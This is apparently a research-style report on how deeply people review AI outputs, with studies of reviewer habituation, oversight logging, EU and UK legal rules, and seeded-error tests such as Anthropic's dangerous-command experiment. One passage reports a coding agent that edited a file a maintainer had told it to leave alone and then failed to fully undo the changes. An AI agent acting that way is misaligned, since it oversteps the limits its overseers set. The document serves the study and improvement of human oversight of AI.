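In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Across 11,429 reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

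They think habituation is the most likely explanation, meaning that reviewers stop looking closely after many uneventful approvals. The pull requests hadn't become smaller. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date, which is evidence that a general improvement in the agents didn't cause the rise. In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written changes fell. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

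The link between approvals and comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reviewer also has less to comment on when the code is good. Like a falling override rate, a rising approval rate can't be interpreted without knowing the AI's error rate, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. People who work with an agent for months might also get better code from it, because they learn which tasks to give it and how to describe them.

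This trend and Agarwal and colleagues' finding that human review of agents' code became more common could both be true. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured what regular reviewers did when they reviewed one, so more changes could get a review while the average review becomes shallower. The periods also barely overlap, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, when the share of unreviewed changes was still high.

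### Checking that leaves no trace

Much of a developer's work with an agent happens before a pull request exists. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they oversee coding agents. The developers described writing standing instructions, listing things the agent must never delete, agreeing a plan with it, and splitting tasks into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. (Coding tools may also ask for permission before an agent runs a command, and these approvals don't appear in the pull request either.)

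Instructions and plans can prevent errors, but they don't count toward review depth because the developer hasn't yet checked the result. Once the code was ready, the developers often relied on shortcuts. Some compared the agent's plan with what they wanted and assumed the agent had followed it. Others read the test results instead of the code. One looked over the outline of each function before submitting anything and asked the agent about any function that seemed unnecessary. These checks can find errors, but a pull request may not show that they took place.

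The interviews also suggest that similar records can come from very different reviews. One developer approved every line, because colleagues would rely on their knowing how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. A third had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Despite this effort, a newcomer to the language could easily miss an error that an experienced Go programmer would see. Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on the developers' accounts and didn't watch them work, so they couldn't establish how common each habit is.

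Checks during the review itself can be just as invisible. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* recommends spending a minute or two on the list of files and the size of the change, then two or three minutes on any edits to the project's automated checks, before reading the rest of the code. A reviewer could do all this, find nothing wrong and leave no comment.

Reviewers may also look at a pull request and decide not to review it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said their willingness to review AI-written code depended on factors such as limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility for it. If a reviewer finds none of these and moves on, the pull request looks the same as one nobody opened.

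### What the public record leaves open

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe two of Devin's pull requests in a project called *instructor* that illustrate the remaining difficulty. In the earlier one, a maintainer told the agent not to edit a certain file, then had to repeat the request because the agent hadn't fully undone its changes. In the later one, the same maintainer approved and merged the code with minimal discussion after it passed 13 of 15 automated checks.

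Mazloomzadeh and colleagues offer this as an example of developers and agents adapting to each other. It is also possible that the reviewer had stopped looking closely, that the later change was easier, or that the reviewer read all of it and found nothing to say. Reading both conversations in full would not settle which of these happened.

Because the code is public too, researchers can look for bugs that reviewers let through. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merged agent-written changes introduced bugs about as often as human-written ones, or less often, though most of the differences were not significant. This is reassuring about the software but doesn't show how well people reviewed it, because careful reviewers of a weak agent's code can let through as many bugs as careless reviewers of a good agent's code. Researchers would also need to know how many of the proposed changes were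 wrong before review.

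## Which further events to log, and what the law asks for

GitHub's public record misses much of the checking that reviewers do, but an organisation that controls its own software can program it to record more. The benefits office could start by adding seven items to its log.

| What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The AI's draft, and the version of the AI that wrote it | What did the officer agree or disagree with? |
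| When the draft appeared on the screen | Had the officer looked at the evidence first? |
| Which documents the officer opened, and for how long | Could the officer have compared the draft with the evidence? |
| The officer's own judgement before seeing the draft | Did the AI change the officer's mind? |
| Changes to the draft | What did the officer correct? |
| Reasons, for agreeing as well as for disagreeing | Which evidence did the officer rely on? |
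| Number of claims waiting | How much pressure was the officer under? |

The office should save the draft itself, because the AI may write a different one if the office runs it again. It should also record the model version, because a new version can have a different error rate, which affects how to interpret overrides. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists compliance questions for hiring tools, including whether the timestamps, model version and stage of the process are enough to reconstruct each event, and whether the system raises an alert if somebody tampers with the log.

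The AI's side of a decision is easier to record than the person's. In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) designed an event log for AI agents and tried it on a simulated coffee shop. For one espresso order, the log records the exact version of the language model and its response time of 691 milliseconds. The event types cover prompts, model calls, tools and handovers between agents, but not a person reading what an agent produced.

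*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for multi-agent systems that includes a record of each human approval. The record contains the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any changes. An auditor could use it to establish what the approver was shown, but not how much of it they read.

### Two reviews of one claim

Officer 7 opened a claim at 10:15 on Tuesday and approved it at 10:41, after reading the draft and taking a phone call. If the officer had instead compared the payslips with the form, the original log would have the same four lines, but the longer log would differ, assuming the software hides the draft until the officer has entered a judgement.

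| | Phone call | Payslips checked |
|---|---|---|
| Documents opened | None | Form, 3 minutes; payslips, 8 minutes |
| Own judgement | "Approve", 10:16 | "Approve", 10:27 |
| Draft shown | "Approve", version 3.2, 10:16 | "Approve", version 3.2, 10:27 |
| Changes to the draft | None | None |
| Reason | "Agree with draft" | "June payslip £912, form £900, still under the limit" |
| Claims waiting | 34 | 34 |

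The officer agreed with the AI and changed nothing in both versions, so override rates and edit counts don't distinguish them, but the document entries do. In the phone-call version, the officer reached a judgement within about a minute and never opened the evidence. In the other, the officer made a check that could have changed the outcome, found a £12 difference and decided that it didn't matter. The queue was equally long both times, so workload alone doesn't explain why the reviews differed.

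### How each entry can mislead

An officer can open a payslip without reading it, so the record of what the officer didn't open is more useful. That record can still mislead if the AI's draft displays an image of the payslip, because the officer can check the figure there. Paper copies and the choice of inactivity cut-off also affect viewing times, as they do other estimates of active time.

The office would do better to use short viewing times to choose claims for a second look, without making any particular time a target. If it blocked approvals until the payslips had been open for two minutes, officers in a hurry would open them and wait. The log would then lose the very short viewing times that used to reveal a cursory review. A cluster of times just above two minutes would be a sign that this was happening.

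An officer who pastes the same reason, "payslips consistent with form", into 300 claims may have checked all the payslips or none, and for routine claims the reason may be true every time. The office could ask for a fact that the draft doesn't contain, such as the date on the latest payslip. An officer can copy the date without thinking about the claim, but has to open the payslip to find it. The log should also record whether the officer or the AI wrote the reason.

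Many organisations ask for reasons only when the reviewer disagrees with the AI. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends a log of overrides "including the reasons why". If overriding the AI means writing a paragraph and approving takes one click, a busy officer has a reason to approve. The toolkit also recommends recording what reviewers considered when making their final decision, which would cover approvals too.

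Substantive changes are hard to fake, but an officer who wants to look diligent can easily pad the list of changes by rewording a sentence in every letter. This is another reason to count corrections of fact separately.

Asking for a judgement first has a bigger drawback, because it alters the review the office is trying to measure. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that makes reviewers finish their own evaluation before it shows them the AI's alongside it, with the differences highlighted. This prevents the AI from influencing the first answer, but reviewers do the whole job themselves, so the organisation loses much of the time the AI might have saved. Reviewers may also become attached to their first answer, like the radiologists who kept their own wrong readings when the AI had the right one. And an officer who only wants to see the draft can type "approve" after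 a few seconds, as in the phone-call example.

The office could reduce the extra work by asking for a first judgement on only a random 50 of its 1,000 claims each month. That wouldn't show how closely officers check the other 950, because they would know from the missing draft which claims were in the sample.

Queue length measures the pressure on officers rather than how deeply they review, but it helps in interpreting the other entries. If officers spend eight minutes on the documents when ten claims are waiting and two minutes on those for similar claims when 60 are waiting, the office probably has a staffing problem. Blaming individual officers would then be unfair and unlikely to help. The ICO toolkit tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload.

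### What distinguished good oversight in an experiment

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well signals like these reveal good oversight of AI agents. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI and concluded that no single behaviour consistently marked effective or ineffective oversight. For instance, a short prompt could come from someone who wasn't thinking or from someone who knew exactly what they wanted, and a long exchange could consist entirely of "this did not work, fix this".

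They then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which means that it broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks provided. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. There were 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, and this is how far participants got:

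| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 out of 71. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A log would record all three as "ran a test".

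Counting checks would also have missed an improvement. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. In the next three, they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first three. Yet the share of tasks with some extra checking barely changed, from about 92% to about 91%. Participants seem to have chosen better checks and understood the results better, though they may also have been getting used to the tasks.

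Some signals were associated with success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The share of time they spent not typing was also higher when they dealt with it (62% against 43%), which fits the idea that careful reviewers spend time reading. But correcting a defect also takes time, so part of the extra five minutes may be a result of finding it.

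Participants' confidence was nearly useless as a sign of success. In 34 of 43 failed tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person. Participants also wore gaze-tracking glasses and a watch that measured their heart and breathing, but neither reliably indicated whether they had dealt with a defect.

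Time was somewhat informative in the experiment, so the interview finding needs a qualification. The tasks were short and the stakes low, and success varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the figures may not transfer to other work. The experiment suggests that the benefits office should record which documents an officer opened, not just how many. If a claim depends on income, an officer who opens the payslips might find an error that an officer who rereads the draft three times can't. The office would still have to plant errors and check the log to learn whether officers who open the payslips catch more of them.

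### Protecting the people whose work is logged

A log that shows which page an officer had open at 10:22 is surveillance of staff. Officers may reasonably fear that a manager will use it to count their breaks. Such fears also make the log less reliable, because officers who expect punishment for short viewing times will leave documents open when they are not reading them.

The office can reduce the intrusion by sampling. Suppose it keeps detailed entries for a random 100 of the 1,000 claims each month, and finds that officers never opened the payslips in 20 of them. It would then estimate that payslips went unopened in 20% of all claims, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is precise enough to notice a serious problem. With ten officers, the sample would include only about ten claims per officer, too few to rank the officers. Staff should know that the office samples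 claims, but not which ones, because they may take more care over claims they know are in the sample.

The office can also delete the detailed entries after a fixed period, once analysts have extracted the monthly figures, and promise not to use the entries for discipline. But if the log shows that an officer hasn't opened a file for months, managers will want to act, and claimants would probably want them to. The office could use the data as grounds for training or for rechecking the officer's past claims, and require separate evidence for anything more serious. It should settle this before it starts recording, since staff are unlikely to trust a rule that managers write after they have found someone to discipline.

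The experiment with coding agents gives another reason to limit logging. Eye tracking and heart monitoring were by far the most intrusive measures, but they revealed less than a record of which tests people ran.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for recruitment and for deciding who qualifies for public benefits. An amendment signed on 8 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), postponed both duties. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Compliance advice that gives August 2026 as the deadline for Annex III systems is out of date.

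*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview from a German engineering association, lists three purposes for these logs, which are to detect risks, help the provider track the system after its sale, and help the organisation using the system monitor its operation. The list doesn't include checking whether reviewers read the evidence, although this could form part of the organisation's monitoring.

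The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system that checks companies' compliance with the Act, treats an operator's identity and several other fields as mandatory for high-risk systems in general. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), however, interprets Article 12 as setting a minimum list only for biometric systems, and VDE's overview agrees. Even the logs required for biometric systems would identify who verified a match without showing how they verified it.

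The oversight duty is more demanding. The European Commission's *Article 14* says overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse what the system produces. These requirements apply to the system and the people around it. An officer may have a working override button and fully understand automation bias, and still approve a claim without reading it.

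The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A benefits office in the EU would therefore have to check whether this rule covers its detailed viewing records before deleting them after a few weeks. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

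An office could comply with the logging rule and still be unable to show that anybody reviewed a claim. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty in Article 12 but fail to support the oversight required by Article 14. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer, their authority, the events that should trigger intervention and the escalation route, and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These records would establish who was responsible for what, but might not show whether the reviewer opened the file.

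### Standards for AI logs

Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the detail. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached the final draft stage. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed it as under development, along with an international standard on human oversight.

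According to VDE's summary of an earlier draft, routine operation, automated monitoring, and interventions by users or operators each trigger a log entry. An override is clearly an intervention, but an officer who reads the payslips and agrees with the AI may not count as intervening, so a log could follow the draft and still omit the officer's check. The draft allows logs to include user IDs where privacy permits, and reserves long-term storage for logs that an organisation needs for legal or regulatory purposes.

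The European standard for the AI Act, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one. The contents page of the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists a heading for "natural persons involved in review" only in the chapter on remote biometric identification. Public consultation on the draft ran until 20 August. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* also finds the arrangement circular, because the Act leaves the details of logging to the standard, while the EU's request to the standards bodies mostly tells them to cover what Article 12 already contains.

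### Insurance denials in Arizona and California

Some US states regulate the review itself. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide medical necessity, and requires them to consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

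These rules address review depth much more directly than a duty to keep logs does. But an insurer still needs records to show that it follows them, such as a log entry showing that the doctor opened the patient's record before signing the denial.

### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

Under UK law since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as "solely automated" if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If the decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on somebody, the organisation must provide safeguards, such as a way to contest it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel provision for law enforcement, contains the same test, which has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics.

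The ICO explained the test in draft guidance published on 31 March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

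These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't sufficient, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The draft also tells organisations to "keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision", so recording only that a human was involved isn't enough. It doesn't specify which fields to log, but the seven additions to the benefits office's log would be one way to comply.

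Most of the criteria concern what a reviewer is able to do, which an organisation can demonstrate with job descriptions and training certificates. Only the last criterion requires the reviewer to look at the evidence. In the draft's example of meaningful involvement, an HR manager reviews data from an automated clocking-in system and then issues a warning for lateness. An auditor would still need a way to distinguish that manager from one who issued the warning without looking at the data.

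The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the guidance still appears to be a draft. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is also due. The law firm Burges Salmon, in its commentary *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), expected the code later in 2026.

### Recruiters who barely looked at low scores

The ICO has found that organisations can sincerely report human review when little takes place. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it spoke to 30 employers that used automated tools to score job candidates on written applications or skills tests, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most believed the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select who went through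 to the next stage.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that in practice the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The regulator frequently saw evidence that managers concentrated on the highest scorers and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Managers rubber-stamped those candidates' scores or, in some cases, didn't intervene at all. The employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

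In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each job candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but looks at the green candidates first, reviews some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager made them. Two applicants for the same job can therefore get very different reviews, with less scrutiny for the one who most needs a second opinion.

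The findings are qualitative, so they don't show what share of rejected candidates received no real review. They do cast doubt on surveys that ask organisations about their own checking, because most of the recruiters would presumably have said they check the AI's outputs. In one government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking.

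The ICO lets employers either ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. The first option removes much of the tool's benefit because, as the ICO acknowledges, employers buy it to reduce the work of reading applications. The second takes less work, but employers have to admit that nobody meaningfully reviews the rejections.

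A log of opened documents would reveal the pattern if the employer analysed it by score. Suppose 200 people apply, and the manager opens the answers of 38 of the 40 green candidates, 21 of the 60 amber ones and two of the 100 red ones. An ordinary log would show only 200 decisions by a named manager. The overall share of applications opened, about 30%, would look low but wouldn't show which candidates the manager had skipped. The shares by colour are 95%, 35% and 2%. The log still wouldn't show whether the manager would have been willing to overrule the score after reading a strong red candidate's answers.

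## Testing reviewers with known errors

An employer could test whether a hiring manager would overrule a wrong score by deliberately giving a strong candidate a red score and seeing whether the manager rejects them. A deliberate mistake of this kind is called a seeded error. Because the employer knows which scores are wrong, it can directly measure the detection rate, the share of seeded errors its managers catch. The ICO's audit toolkit lists a version of this, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as one option for checking that human review is meaningful.

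### Planting an error without harming anyone

Suppose a claimant at the benefits office earns £1,900 a month, which is over the limit, and the AI has correctly drafted a refusal. The office's software changes the draft to say that the claimant earns £900 and qualifies. The payslips in the file still show £1,900. The officer gets no warning, and the claim looks like any other in the queue. If the officer approves the draft, the software holds the letter back. It then notifies the officer of the test, restores the AI's original draft and prompts the officer for a real decision, so the claimant gets the right answer a few minutes late.

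The office should base its seeds on mistakes the AI has made, and the file must contain the evidence that exposes them. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI as a search for cues, which can succeed only if the searcher has access to them. If the payslips were missing from the file, an officer who approved the false £900 would fail the test even though nobody could have detected the error.

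The office could also invent a whole claim, which would test the entire process rather than just the officer. A crime laboratory in Houston tests its work with invented cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that staff buy blood with a known alcohol content, remove the supplier's label and pack the tubes in a standard police kit under an invented name and driving licence number. A quality division separate from the laboratory sections runs the programme. From 2015 to 2018 it submitted 973 test cases, of which the laboratory completed 901. Analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

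Secrecy matters because people may do better when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones, both missing things and reporting things that weren't there.

An office has to count false alarms as well as catches, since an officer who rejects every draft will catch every seeded error. Suppose one officer catches 60% of seeded errors and rejects 5% of correct drafts, while another catches 80% and rejects 14%. Both score 1.9 on the signal detection measure z(d) − z(f), where d is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate. The second officer is therefore more willing to reject drafts but no better at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) prefers a variant of this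 measure for baggage X-rays, because images with a threat vary more than images without one.

To measure false alarms, the office needs some drafts it knows are correct, for instance because blind re-review has confirmed them. It should also count a planted error as caught only if the officer corrected that error.

### How many errors to plant

If officers catch 50 of 100 seeds, the detection rate is 50%, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points:

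1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.098

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The estimate is precise enough to distinguish an office whose officers catch most errors from one whose officers catch hardly any.

Finding out whether the rate has changed takes many more seeds, because both measurements are uncertain. Suppose the rate falls from 50% to 40%. The office wants an 80% chance of noticing (the power of the test), and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level). The number of seeds it needs in each period is:

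(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

An office that plants 20 seeds a month, or 2% of its claims, would need more than 19 months for each period. Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% takes only about 91 seeds per period, which the office could plant in less than five months. A small office can therefore detect a sharp fall in review depth fairly quickly, but not a gradual one.

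Both formulas treat every seed as an independent trial. Results from the same officer or on the same kind of mistake tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is usually larger than the formulas suggest. Estimates for individual officers are even less certain. If an officer catches five seeds out of ten, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from roughly 24% to 76%, which is too wide to justify a reprimand.

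### Threat images at airports

Airports have the longest experience with seeded errors. While a screener inspects X-ray images of passengers' bags, a system called threat image projection sometimes adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it.

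In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied how many projected images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They analysed 1,199,838 images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They split each screener's results into two halves and used the agreement between the halves to calculate reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. A common minimum for reliability is 0.7. If the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, reliability should be at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9.

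About 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, gives the reliability of a longer test. If a test has reliability r and the airport makes it k times as long, the new reliability is:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Doubling the 100 images raises the reliability from 0.7 to 0.82, and quadrupling them raises it to 0.90. The formula matched the airport's data well.

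The hit rate rose over the four years until most screeners scored near the top, which made the test worse at separating them. In the last half-year, it took 189 images to reach 0.7 and 728 to reach 0.9, more than any screener had seen in that time. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

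A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as a knack for noticing projections. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items, and a screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the item. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a similar link in one dataset but not in another, so the larger study adds substantial evidence. However, screeners found a higher share of projections than of real items, so a screener who catches 90% of projections probably catches fewer than 90% of real threats. The scores are therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating the true detection rate.

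The airport data also don't measure false alarms. The system counted how often screeners stopped bags without a projection, but many of those bags broke other rules, such as those on liquids.

The benefits office can't easily copy the airport's numbers. Each of its ten officers handles about 100 claims a month. If it seeded claims at the airport's rate of 2.9%, an officer would take nearly three years to see 100 seeds. The office can measure its overall detection rate but should be very reluctant to rank individual officers.

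### A dangerous command among the permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before taking an action such as running a command. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

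Neither figure settles that, because most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a user may reject a plan just because they want something done differently.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the displayed text was different. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned the prompts.

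Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two points. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repeatedly approving harmless commands makes people less attentive. But testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command, so part of the drop could reflect who was still being tested at that point.

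Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing most permission prompts with its own "auto mode", in which an automated check allows or blocks each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that it had allowed. A seeded test should also measure false alarms, but Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode.

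The testers were also not working on their own projects. A command that deletes everything is less alarming in a practice environment than in a folder with two years of one's own work, so real users may well catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how harmful each action was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These users had their own projects at stake, but they weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. The experiment is better evidence about human review because everyone faced a command they should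 have refused.

### Flawed drafts of messages to patients

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a smaller test that Biro and colleagues ran with doctors. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits had removed the errors.

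On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. Each flawed draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician addressed all four. Medical Economics reports that some of the errors had serious implications for patient safety. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

The study used four errors, so it gives little evidence about how often physicians would catch other kinds of mistakes, and recruiting more physicians wouldn't have changed that. It is also unclear whether the setting led physicians to catch more errors than they would in a working clinic, or fewer. They may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting. But 22% of the drafts were wrong, probably a higher share than in a clinic, and people generally find errors more easily when errors are common.

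Organisations can use the same kind of test to judge whether a change helps reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display, designed for the study, that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. A company that measured only speed and confidence could therefore wrongly conclude that the display had made reviewers more accurate.

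### When a fault does the planting

Sometimes a malfunction produces wrong outputs. For example, a software fault at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline gave call workers some wrong risk scores (on a scale from 1 to 20). Deliberately showing them wrong scores would have been unethical, since a child could come to harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead used the cases affected by the fault. They recalculated the scores the workers should have seen and compared the workers' decisions with both the wrong and the corrected scores.

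The tool also flagged cases in which it gave a child a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal from home. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a flagged case. The fault wrongly added this flag to some cases and left it off others.

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Other cases with a displayed score of 11–15 | around 30% |
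| All cases displayed with the flag | 66% |
| Cases displayed with the flag by mistake | 57% |

The workers investigated about twice as many of the families whose risk the tool had understated. If they had simply followed the score, the first two rows would match. Among cases that should have had the flag, they investigated roughly the same share whatever score the tool showed, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

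The investigations also suggest the workers had good reasons. After a visit, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first row, compared with 15% of those in the second.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the cases flagged by mistake (last row), and below the top scores, there was no clear sign that they investigated overstated cases less often than correctly scored ones.

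"Correct" here means the score the model would have given with the right data, which can still be a poor guide to a child's safety. Some recalculated scores also differed because the facts had changed, for example when the county identified a different person as the suspected abuser. The score is only one consideration, so a worker may have good reason not to investigate a family with a high score. The study therefore doesn't provide a detection rate like the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment.

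After talking to county staff, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers coped as well as they did because the original records were still correct where the tool had read zero, and because the workers knew how to read those records from doing the job before the tool existed. Workers hired later might do worse. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of reasons might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers to skip the records.

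The benefits office could do something similar if its supplier reported a fault. It would run the corrected AI on the affected claims, find those where the draft changes, and count how many of the wrong drafts officers had caught at the time. This works only if the office saved the original drafts. The office would also have to correct the decisions that officers got wrong, because those letters would already have gone out.

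### Court orders withdrawn in 2025

Two US federal judges withdrew orders in the summer of 2025 because of errors introduced by AI. According to FedScoop, the errors included misquotations and references to parties who weren't in the case. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges had signed the rulings.

Wingate (2025), the judge in the Mississippi case, explains in a letter that a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. The court published an early draft on 20 July that had skipped the usual levels of review, and replaced it three days later after the defendants pointed out problems. In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. The judge, Neals (2025), writes that this draft was also issued without the standard review, on 30 June. The defence lawyers pointed out the mistakes in a letter dated 22 July.

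By the judges' own accounts, the review of the drafts never took place, although the public record contained a signed order. These incidents therefore don't show how well people detect errors when they look. Wingate has since required a second clerk to review every draft independently and to attach a printout of each case the draft cites. The printouts are useful because they leave a trace of somebody looking up the cases.

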